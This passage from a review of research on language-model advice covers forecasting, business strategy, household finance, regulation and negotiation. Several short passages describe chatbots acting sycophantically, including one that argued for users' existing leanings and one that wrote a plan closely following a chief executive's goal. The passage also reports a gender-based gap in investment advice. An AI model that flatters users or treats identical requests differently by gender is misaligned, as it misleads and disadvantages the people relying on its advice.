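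Even with access to market data, the models were still too optimistic. They predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of the tasks, but only 51% of the shares rose. The researchers had used hindsight to keep only tasks in which the evidence at the time pointed towards what later happened, so a model that read the evidence well would have predicted gains about half the time. The models got the direction right in roughly 80% of these tasks, but they would be less accurate in real trading, where the evidence doesn't always point the right way.

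However, the moves they predicted were typically about 40% as large as the actual ones. Some caution is sensible, because much of a share's movement is unpredictable and a good forecast leaves that part out.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident on other questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Even the best calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average gap of 12 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The gap was about 40 points for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, so the extra reasoning did not make that model's confidence more reliable.

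The wording of the question also affects the forecast. Cho and Koshiyama (*OptimismBench*, 2026) asked 16 models how likely a plan was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. For GPT-5.4 their sum averaged about 110%, and 14 models were above 100%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were below it. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but a model that overrates whichever outcome the question mentions would produce the same total. In the two models they checked, it made little difference whether the plan was the user's own or somebody else's, so flattery is an unlikely cause. A manager who asks GPT-5.4 only how likely a plan is to succeed will probably get a higher figure than its answer about failure would imply.

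## Strategy advice that barely changes with the company

A manager who gets a share price forecast from a chatbot can compare it with the actual price a month later. Strategy advice is harder to check, because nobody finds out how the strategy a company didn't follow would have gone. But researchers can change the company described in the question and see whether the advice changes too. In a 2026 study of leading models, the advice usually stayed the same.

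### Seven choices between opposite strategies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked language models to choose one strategy from each of seven opposed pairs. A company can differentiate, by offering something distinctive that customers will pay more for, or compete on low cost. It can use AI to augment its workers, helping them do their jobs, or to automate the jobs. It can put long-term or short-term results first. The other four choices were between centralised and decentralised organisation, competition and collaboration, radical and incremental change, and exploring new opportunities and exploiting existing strengths.

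The researchers ran 15,000 simulations across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* puts the number of questions in the tens of thousands. The researchers varied the wording of the questions and the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate.

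Almost all the models recommended differentiation whatever the company, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study. They nearly always chose augmentation over automation and preferred the long term to the short term. Their only clear disagreement was over whether to explore or exploit. ChatGPT tended to favour exploring, while others leaned towards exploiting.

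The models often kept the same preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons, and a detailed description of the company weakened it only modestly. When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both strategies. A company that tries to have both the most distinctive product and the lowest price may end up with neither, even though the advice can sound prudent.

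If most companies did better by differentiating, a good adviser would usually recommend it, so giving many companies the same answer isn't wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when a company is an exception. For instance, the models preferred long-term strategies even where short-term measures could decide whether the company survived. However, the models had to pick one option, while a normal chatbot reply might say when the other would be better.

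Romasanta and colleagues blame the text that the models were trained on. Business writers now praise differentiation, augmentation and collaboration, and criticize hierarchy and selling a standard product on price. The models seem to repeat these attitudes and neglect cost leadership, the well-established strategy of keeping costs below those of rivals. *Mean Articulation Machines* similarly attributes both the successes and failures of language models at strategic tasks to their sensitivity to how often things appear in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but the simulations show only which strategies the models favor, not why. The preference could also come from the people who rate answers during later training, who might like fashionable strategies too.

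Human consultants also follow fashions. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to a junior consultant with a new business degree. They tested only models, so they can't say how much better a senior consultant would have done.

### The same advice for two opposite companies

Suppose a company makes plain cardboard boxes. It sells 10 million a year at 40 cents each and spends 34 cents a box to make them, so it earns $600,000 a year. Its closest rival spends 38 cents a box. Suppose also that a small workshop spends $900 making each oak table and sells it for $1,400, while factory-made tables sell for $500. The box maker and the table maker both ask a chatbot whether to differentiate or compete on price, and both get advice to differentiate.

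This is good advice for the workshop, which could never make a table cheaply enough to compete with the factory. It could be expensive for the box maker. Printed designs and better cardboard might add 3 cents to the cost of each box. If the warehouses won't pay more, the company's profit falls by half, to $300,000. If it raises its price to 43 cents, the warehouses can buy plain boxes from the rival for less. The company's real advantage is that its costs are 4 cents lower, and the advice makes no use of it.

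A competent adviser would first have asked how the warehouses choose a supplier, how the box maker's costs compare with its rivals', and how many orders it would lose by charging a cent more. Some customers might pay for next-day delivery, in which case a little differentiation would make sense. The adviser would have asked the workshop why people pay $1,400 for its tables, whether anyone else could copy them, and how much cash it has, since a workshop that can't pay next month's wages has a more urgent problem than its brand.

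The workshop's owner got the right answer but learned little from it, because a company that makes cardboard boxes got it too.

### How a stock answer differs from sycophancy

A stock answer follows common management writing rather than the user's opinion. If the box maker's owner had said they wanted to cut costs, a sycophantic chatbot would have found reasons to do so, while one giving a stock answer would still have recommended differentiation. The plan ChatGPT wrote for Krafton's chief executive had a different fault, since it followed his goal closely.

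The same chatbot may support an owner's preference if they mention one, as happened to participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and give the fashionable answer if they don't. The strategy study varied the company and the wording but not the user's opinion, so it doesn't show which tendency is stronger when the two conflict.

Users can reduce sycophancy by withholding their opinion, but that doesn't prevent stock answers. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary recommends asking for strong arguments for the less fashionable option, such as competing on price, and treating advice to do both as a warning sign. The box maker would then at least see the case for low costs. But a model can probably write a persuasive case for either strategy, so the owner still has to work out which one fits the company.

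### Why several models can agree and still be wrong

Someone who doubts one chatbot's advice may ask a few others. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they could have disagreed.

Suppose the box maker's owner starts out thinking the two strategies are equally likely to be the better one. They ask seven advisers, each of whom picks the better strategy 70% of the time, and all seven say "differentiate". If the advisers make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of differentiation are now (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. If all seven always give the same answer, the last six add no information, and the chance that differentiation is better is only 70%. And if they would all say "differentiate" to any company, the chance is still 50%, however many of them the owner asks.

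Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies everyday questions and recorded 127,918 answers. Computer science made up 90% of the answers about what to study, and *Man's Search for Meaning* made up 73% of the answers about which book would change the reader's life. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer led them to give the same second answer.

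This was one person's experiment, though an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures. The models also had no stored information about the user, so there was little to make their answers differ from person to person. Collier found that specific details about a person's situation did change the answers, which is more encouraging than the strategy study, where details about the company had little effect. The type of question may explain the difference. "What should I study?" has hundreds of possible answers, and a detail can bring up a new one, whereas a model's general preference can more easily determine the answer when there are only two strategies to choose from.

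Stock answers are also a worry for companies because, as Neely points out, competitors can ask the same models and get the same list of risks and recommended moves. If every rival follows the same advice to differentiate by adding a feature, that feature is no longer distinctive. Neely suggests that a board reading a strategy paper written with AI should ask what in it a competitor could not have generated that morning.

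### A GPT-4 mentor for Kenyan businesses

The strategy study shows only what models recommend. An earlier field experiment, run from May to November 2023, measured what happens to businesses that take the advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés, and about nine in ten earned a monthly profit of $15 to $340.

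The researchers built a WhatsApp assistant on GPT-4 and gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to it. Its instructions described the kind of business it would advise, so that it might suggest an informal savings group rather than venture capital to an owner who needed capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a business training guide, which they hardly used.

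The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over two months and combined revenue and profit into one measure of performance. They found no significant average effect. Their two main estimates, which limit the influence of extreme values in different ways, were 0.05 and -0.01 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the businesses' results varied).

The assistant could still have had an effect on average. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate goes up to 0.16 standard deviations, or a gain of roughly 13% if converted at the same rate as the paper's other results. *Training Entrepreneurs*, a review by McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), reports that ordinary business courses raise profits by an average of 10.7%. So the assistant might have been about as good as a typical course, or slightly harmful.

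The researchers had also planned to compare owners whose businesses had been performing above the median with those below it. With the assistant, the stronger half did about 15% better than similar owners without it, and the weaker half did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says the stronger owners "may have benefited by over 15%". The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero.

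Owners in the stronger and weaker halves sent the assistant similar numbers of messages about similar topics, and the average owner received about 24 suggestions. The researchers trained a program to guess which half an owner was in, but it did no better than chance, whether it used the owner's questions or the assistant's answers.

The difference seems to come from which suggestions the owners followed. When weaker owners described recent changes to their business, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the assistant. Discounts and advertising lose money unless they bring in enough extra sales. Stronger owners described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet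 café owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

The researchers conclude that the stronger owners were better at judging which advice suited their business. That may be right, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign judgement, and stronger businesses may also have had more cash to try a new idea or more customers to sell cold drinks to. The analysis of what the owners changed was exploratory and relied partly on counting words in the owners' descriptions.

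On narrower tasks, weaker workers often gain the most from AI. Marsheck reports in *AI for social good* that when Boston Consulting Group gave its strategy consultants access to an AI platform, the below-average performers improved more than the others. Otis and colleagues think this is because a person can often use the answer to a narrow task with little change, while a business owner has to choose among many suggestions.

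Other research also suggests that models are more useful for producing options than for choosing between them. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 business students, found that those with a language model came up with more strategic alternatives. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared GPT-4 with people at finding past cases similar to a company's problem. People missed some good comparisons but were better at rejecting misleading ones than GPT-4, which often relied on superficial similarities. For example, a box maker might resemble a furniture maker because both are small manufacturers in the same town, even though their customers buy for opposite reasons.

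### Trials since the Kenyan experiment

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the Kenyan owners might do better with a current model. They might also have improved with practice, but McKenzie and colleagues say the two-month follow-up was too short to show this.

Some more recent trials have found large gains, but they tested training in how to use AI rather than a chatbot's advice. In a Czech experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, firms with 10 to 12 workers on average attended workshops on using AI for marketing, product development and financial management. Nine months later, their monthly profits had risen by around €500, enough to earn back the cost of the course in a month. These results are preliminary. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, in which some firms learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those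 firms found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. The largest revenue gains were among the most successful firms, which loosely resembles the Kenyan result. In both trials, the firms used AI for many things besides advice.

A much larger experiment used an algorithm to choose training for new sellers on a Chinese shopping site, based on current data from their shops. Revenue rose by 1.7% among sellers who were offered the training, although only about one in eight completed a task. The sellers also spent more on marketing, so it is unclear whether they made more profit. The algorithm picked from existing lessons and did not hold open-ended conversations, but it had facts about each business that the Kenyan assistant got only if the owner mentioned them.

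MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's article suggests giving business chatbots information such as a firm's accounts to help filter out generic advice. The strategy study gives some reason to doubt this, because describing the company did not help much in that study. But sales figures may constrain an answer more than a description does. If the box maker's chatbot had the costs and prices of every order, it would at least have the numbers that are evidence against printed designs.

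MAIA's *Results* reports a before-and-after survey of coffee farmers in Colombia who were coached by a chatbot. 55% of the farmers said they had fully followed its recommendations, and the share whose businesses had both kinds of formal registration rose from 2% to 17%. But the survey covered only users, so it can't show how many would have registered anyway. Following advice also doesn't prove that it was good, as the weaker Kenyan owners found.

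Two randomised trials now under way should give better evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) covers 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala, half of whom were given a chatbot mentor that focuses on understanding customers and increasing demand. They have access for a year, much longer than the two months in Kenya, and the trial runs until the end of 2027. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026) covers 600 unregistered firms in four equal groups. One group gets an AI assistant, one gets business management software, one gets both and one gets neither, so the researchers can separate the effect of the assistant from that of better record-keeping. The final survey is due in 2027.

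## Investment and household finance advice

Household finance advice is easier to judge than strategy advice, because economists broadly agree on how people should save and invest over a lifetime. By that standard, recent models mostly give sound advice. But the amount they recommend putting into stocks depends heavily on the user's answer to one question, and people often answer it differently when asked again. A chatbot also doesn't have the legal duties of a licensed adviser.

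### A thousand simulated lives

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's financial advice every year of their adult lives. To get questions from ordinary savers, they asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The messages were short. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

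The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year, a program picks messages from a survey participant of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. A smaller model converts the answer into dollar amounts to spend, to keep in bonds and savings accounts, and to put into stock funds, individual stocks or other risky assets such as crypto and gold. The program then draws the year's pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, based on American data.

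For example, one simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 before tax and had $24,380 in savings. The messages came from someone who wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of essential expenses somewhere safe, automatically investing 15% to 25% of pay, and setting aside a fixed amount each month for fun. The smaller model turned this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 more in bonds and savings accounts, and $12,445 more in stock funds.

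The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of saving. It assumes that people want a fairly steady standard of living, even though they may lose a job and their income falls when they retire. They should therefore save in good years, draw on their savings in bad ones and spend them down in retirement. They should own stocks, which have higher average returns than bonds, and spread the money over many companies. The share in stocks should fall later in life. Young people can take more risk with their savings than people about to retire because they have decades of wages ahead, which work somewhat like a safe investment.

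### Where the advice is sound

A third of the survey participants owned no stocks, and the average participant held about 30% of their savings in stocks. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, which made up around 65% of their savings on average, a share that declined after about age 45. Most of their stock holdings were in diversified funds. In every age group, more than a fifth of the participants had less than $10,000, whereas almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

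GPT-5.2 also adjusted its advice sensibly to what people wrote. When people mentioned the economy, usually inflation or a possible recession, the model recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of their income and holding about 2 points less in stocks. When they mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less. It also raised useful matters that people had left out. Keeping money within easy reach came up in 84% of its answers, compared with only 6% of participants' messages.

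The simulation probably makes the advice look better than it would be in practice, because the simulated people follow it perfectly for their whole lives. When the researchers applied one year's advice to the participants' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The study also can't show whether people who receive such advice would act on it.

### Where it departs from the theory

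GPT-5.2 told people to save more than economic theory can easily justify. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's wellbeing compared with this year's, which is normally slightly below 1. Choukhmane and colleagues needed a factor of 1.034 to reproduce the savings GPT-5.2 recommended. A factor that high would mean that people care more about next year than about this one. The researchers point out that a high target may be useful if people tend to save less than an adviser tells them to. But someone who follows the advice exactly will go without things they could have afforded.

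The model also relied on rules of thumb. About 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. For retired people, over 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings a year, which matches a rule many financial advisers use. Under the theory, almost everyone would withdraw more.

The advice after a job loss may be the most harmful departure from the theory. When a simulated person's income fell by roughly half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, although the person had built up savings for exactly this situation. Under the theory, spending would barely fall.

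GPT-5.2 rarely advised people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen to return to the intended mix. For example, someone who wants 60% of their money in stocks but has 66% after a good year would sell some stocks. Its advice tended to cover where new savings should go and leave existing ones alone, so the portfolio drifted with the market.

Some of these faults depended on how people asked. The researchers tried a structured request that gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about taxes and returns, and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The discount factor fell to a more normal 0.99, and recommended spending dropped less after a job loss, but the model still did not rebalance. When the researchers only added the missing figures to the participants' own messages, the advice changed little, so the instructions seem to have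 mattered more than the figures.

Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice, so these habits are not peculiar to one model.

### How the advice varies with who asks

The researchers repeated the simulation using messages from one group of participants at a time, while keeping everyone's luck with jobs and markets the same. Average wealth at age 60 differed by about 4% to 6% between groups:

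| Whose messages the simulation used | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 less | Less in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 less | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 less | Less in stocks |

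Women might get different advice because they write different messages, or because the model treats women differently. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When the label matched the writer's gender, GPT-5.2 recommended 1.5 percentage points less in stock funds for women than for men. About two thirds of this gap came from the content of the messages. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep money.

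The remaining third came from the label alone, which is hard to defend because identical messages got different advice. The part that came from the messages' content may be partly appropriate, since a person with debts has reason to be careful. Labels giving the writer's race had no measurable effect, although a name or dialect might.

These gaps are small compared with the random variation in the answers one person gets. Across five runs of the same messages, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. A single user is unlikely to notice a gap of 1.5 points, but it can add up over a lifetime of advice.

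### The weight of stated risk tolerance

Financial advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested how much this risk tolerance counts in language models' investment recommendations, compared with other facts about the client. The researchers gave GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 a list of 20 investment products and 1,000 invented client profiles, which included age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance and how long the client planned to invest. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the recommendations from these facts, and measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

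Risk tolerance had 88% of the predictive weight in GPT-4o's advice on how much to put in stocks, and between 54% and 69% in the GPT-5.4 models' advice. Income hardly mattered. Age and the length of the investment came well behind risk tolerance, although the largest GPT-5.4 model used the facts about clients more evenly. Making the models search the web did not reliably reduce the weight of risk tolerance. That weight fell to 81% for GPT-4o but rose from 54% to 63% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients.

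Ross and Lo distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from their capacity for it, which depends on their resources and on when they need the money. Suppose two people say they are comfortable with a lot of risk. One is 30 and saving for retirement, and the other is 58 and needs the money for a house next year. A portfolio of mostly stocks could suit the first, but a bad year could leave the second unable to buy the house.

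In the life-cycle simulation, GPT-5.2's advice changed with age. The weights also depend partly on which clients the researchers invented, so these results don't show that models consider only risk tolerance.

### The same client on a different day

Relying on stated risk tolerance is a bigger problem because people's answers are often inconsistent. Of the people who answered the same question in a US survey in both 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different one of its four answers the second time.

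Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these answers to test seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote two profiles for each of 800 households, differing only in whether they included the 2007 or the 2009 risk answer. They sent 77,014 requests, including follow-up tests, and all but four replies contained a readable stock share. They set aside 7,182 replies because those requests had shown clients' risk ratings one point too high.

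Each model recommended different stock shares for a household's two profiles, with an average gap of between 10 points for the steadiest model and 16 for the least steady. Among households whose answer had changed, the gap was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical request moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. However, the differences were similar, at 11 to 18 points, for 171 people in a Basel and Berlin study who had answered a risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

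In one follow-up test, every client's answer moved by exactly one level, and the recommended stock share moved by 33.5 points on average. Suppose a client has $100,000, and a chatbot recommends 30% in stocks after a cautious answer and 63.5% after the next riskier one. If stocks then fall by 30% and everything else keeps its value, the results are:

| | Cautious answer | Next riskier answer |
|---|---|---|
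| Amount in stocks | $30,000 | $63,500 |
| Loss | $9,000 | $19,050 |
| Portfolio after the fall | $91,000 | $80,950 |

Ticking the neighbouring box leaves the client $10,050 poorer. If stocks had risen by 30% instead, the cautious answer would have cost the client the same amount. For clients who had originally said they would take no risk, the recommendation moved by about 40 points, which would make the gap about $12,000.

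Some change in the advice is right, since a client who has become more willing to take risks should usually hold more stocks. But Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models respond to a client's answer 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as its reliability justifies. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and the excess would be much smaller if people's answers were more reliable than the survey suggests.

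Human advisers also respond to stated risk tolerance, but less strongly. Bakshi and colleagues did not test any people, but they cite *From Humans to Algorithms* (Matthias Rumpf and colleagues, 2026), which found that a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as the advice of professional and lay advisers did. The human advice was not necessarily better. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found that advisers' own characteristics and portfolios influenced what they recommended to others.

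Warning the models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable made most models' recommendations steadier, but it also raised the average recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who said they would take no financial risk. The increase may help a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the wishes of one who answered accurately.

A clarifying question worked much better. Bakshi and colleagues showed the models a client's earlier and current answers, along with an exchange in which the adviser asked whether the client had changed their mind. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted change in the stock share fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still adjusted their advice fully when the client said the change was deliberate. However, the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and a real client may not know why their answer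 changed.

### What a licensed adviser must ask and answer for

Regulators require licensed advisers to make recommendations that suit the client. According to Ross and Lo, advisers must consider the client's risk tolerance, age and income, how long they will invest and how soon they may need cash. Bakshi and colleagues, citing European Securities and Markets Authority guidelines, add that advisers must collect reliable information and check that it is consistent. Robo-advisers, automated services that build portfolios from a questionnaire, have a similar duty. Ross and Lo write that they must meet a fiduciary standard, which means acting in the client's best interest.

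A licensed adviser also owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity cover, which can pay for losses caused by bad advice. Chatbots offer neither protection, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out. If a licensed adviser put the 58-year-old house buyer's money into stocks and they fell, the buyer might have a claim, but a buyer who followed a chatbot would probably have to bear the loss.

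In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not apply an adviser's duties to general-purpose chatbots. It has published its position that people who use them are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer, disputes this position in the opinion piece *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (the perimeter is the boundary of what the FCA regulates).

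In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), by its executive director Sheldon Mills. One of the review's main recommendations was to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter. The law firm Skadden explains in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) that the FCA should start examining the effects of general-purpose models within three to six months, rather than regulate chatbots immediately. It could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

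In October the FCA called on AI providers to do more to protect consumers (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said it would not push for a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

About 26% of people in the UK trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, but few realise that the chatbots provide no formal way to seek redress, according to JURIST's *UK financial regulator publishes landmark AI review*.

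### Access, cost and human advisers

Some people who ask a chatbot for financial advice may not otherwise consult a professional. The FCA lists gaps in access to advice among the long-standing problems that AI could help to reduce. Around half of adults in the US and the UK use AI for financial guidance, according to industry surveys cited by Choukhmane and colleagues, and that may already be more than the share who consult a human adviser. Someone without a savings plan mainly needs standard advice, such as building an emergency fund and buying diversified funds. The models in the life-cycle study generally gave this advice, but they are less dependable for choosing an exact percentage of stocks.

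Human advice also has well-known faults. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes it as costly, biased and skewed toward the wealthy. The study compared the portfolios that 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. The advisers seemed to project their own investment preferences onto the clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did, but this did little to reduce long-term volatility.

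King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) estimates that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious model's. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the first figure to about £190,300, almost eliminating the human advantage. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers in one version of its test.

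Most models in this study were more cautious than professionals, while in the life-cycle study GPT-5.2's advice would have moved most people into more stocks. These findings are compatible because the life-cycle study compared the advice with what ordinary people hold, and many hold few stocks or none.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy favour having AI write a first draft that a qualified professional can challenge or override. The client would then have a licensed person to hold responsible, but would presumably still pay a fee.

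## Advice before and during a negotiation

Unlike a saver acting on a chatbot's investment advice, a negotiator needs the other side to agree. Usually, all the chatbot knows about the other side is what the user has told it. Advice that makes the user more ambitious may lead to a better deal or lose one that both sides wanted.

### How a hopeful estimate can lose a deal

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would still accept. It depends on their outside option, meaning what they will do if the talks fail. The bargaining range runs from the seller's reservation price up to the buyer's. If the seller's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, there is no range, so they won't reach a deal.

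Suppose a candidate would accept as little as $80,000 a year from a new employer, because their current job is worth that much to them. The employer would pay up to $90,000. Any salary between the two figures suits both sides, and at $85,000 each would be $5,000 a year better off than with no deal.

An employer offers a candidate $85,000, and the candidate asks a chatbot whether to take it. The candidate describes their achievements at length but can tell the chatbot nothing about the employer's budget or the other applicants. The chatbot replies that another offer worth $92,000 is likely. The candidate then refuses anything lower, but the employer can't go above $90,000, so the talks end. If the other offer never comes, both sides have lost $5,000 a year.

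Holding out is sometimes right. If the chance of the $92,000 offer is p, and the candidate otherwise keeps the current job, waiting is worth $80,000 + $12,000p on average. That is more than $85,000 only if p is above 5/12, or about 42%. At a 20% chance, waiting is worth $82,400. So the candidate needs more than the word "likely". They need a rough probability and the basis for it, such as whether another company has been in touch.

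Asking for more can also help. A candidate who asks for $88,000 instead of the planned $82,000 may well get a higher salary. But if advice raises the lowest salary the candidate will accept above the most the employer will pay, they can't reach an agreement.

### Why people overrate their own case

Even without a chatbot's help, people can misjudge what is fair in their own favour. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had pairs bargain over a deal while a strike cost both sides money, and the bargainers' ideas of a fair outcome leaned towards their own side. This matters because people will often take a loss rather than accept a payoff they consider unfair, as Loewenstein explains in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

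A later series of experiments used a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One person in each pair played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same case file and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it. The motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'. Since everybody had the same information, the difference must have come from how they interpreted it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*. They attribute the difference to people evaluating the evidence selectively, and report a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

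*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) then tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle the motorcycle case, and each side paid $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they did not settle, the judge's award would apply. It was $30,560, but the students did not know this. The results counted towards their grades. Before the talks, the students in about half the pairs read a short note saying that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

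| | No list | Both sides listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages correspond to nine failures out of 26 and one out of 23. With so few cases, the true effect could be much smaller, but the gap between the guesses also shrank, which supports the explanation. Telling people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. People who learned of it expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

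A chatbot that favours its user can make the bias worse by adding arguments for the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot, which argued more for a person's initial leaning than against it, would have this effect on a litigant who was already too hopeful. ChatGPT likewise started from one side's position when it wrote a pressure plan for Krafton's chief executive. One-sided accounts cause similar trouble in private quarrels. Asking the chatbot for weaknesses in one's own case is more promising.

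But the students wrote their own lists, and reading a chatbot's list may not change a person's mind as much. Both students in each pair also did the exercise. Someone who does it alone, against an opponent who is still overconfident, might mostly concede more.

### Bargaining with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured what people gain when a language model helps them while they bargain. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a good trade could benefit both sides, but players knew only their own values. On each of a game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the trade went to one of them at random.

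Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game the model was an adviser that suggested a move, which the player could change. In another it was a coach that commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third it was a delegate that made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the help on any turn. The researchers measured how much of the greatest possible gain each group achieved. They compared the results with an earlier experiment without AI, in which 72 groups had achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain.

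| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades agreed in 81 games | 324 | 372 | 352 |
| Average joint gain per trade, in game units | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| Share of the possible gain, compared with groups without AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Players who would choose this help again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The adviser was the most popular kind of help but brought almost no gain. Only the delegate seemed to make groups better off, and its gain is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The claim of a significant increase in the paper's abstract is therefore too strong. The comparison groups also came from a different experiment, although the pay and recruitment rules were the same.

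Zhu and colleagues blame the players for the adviser's poor results. About 29% of those who asked the adviser for an offer changed it before sending it, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only about 31% changed the offer they had drafted, and players kept their decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

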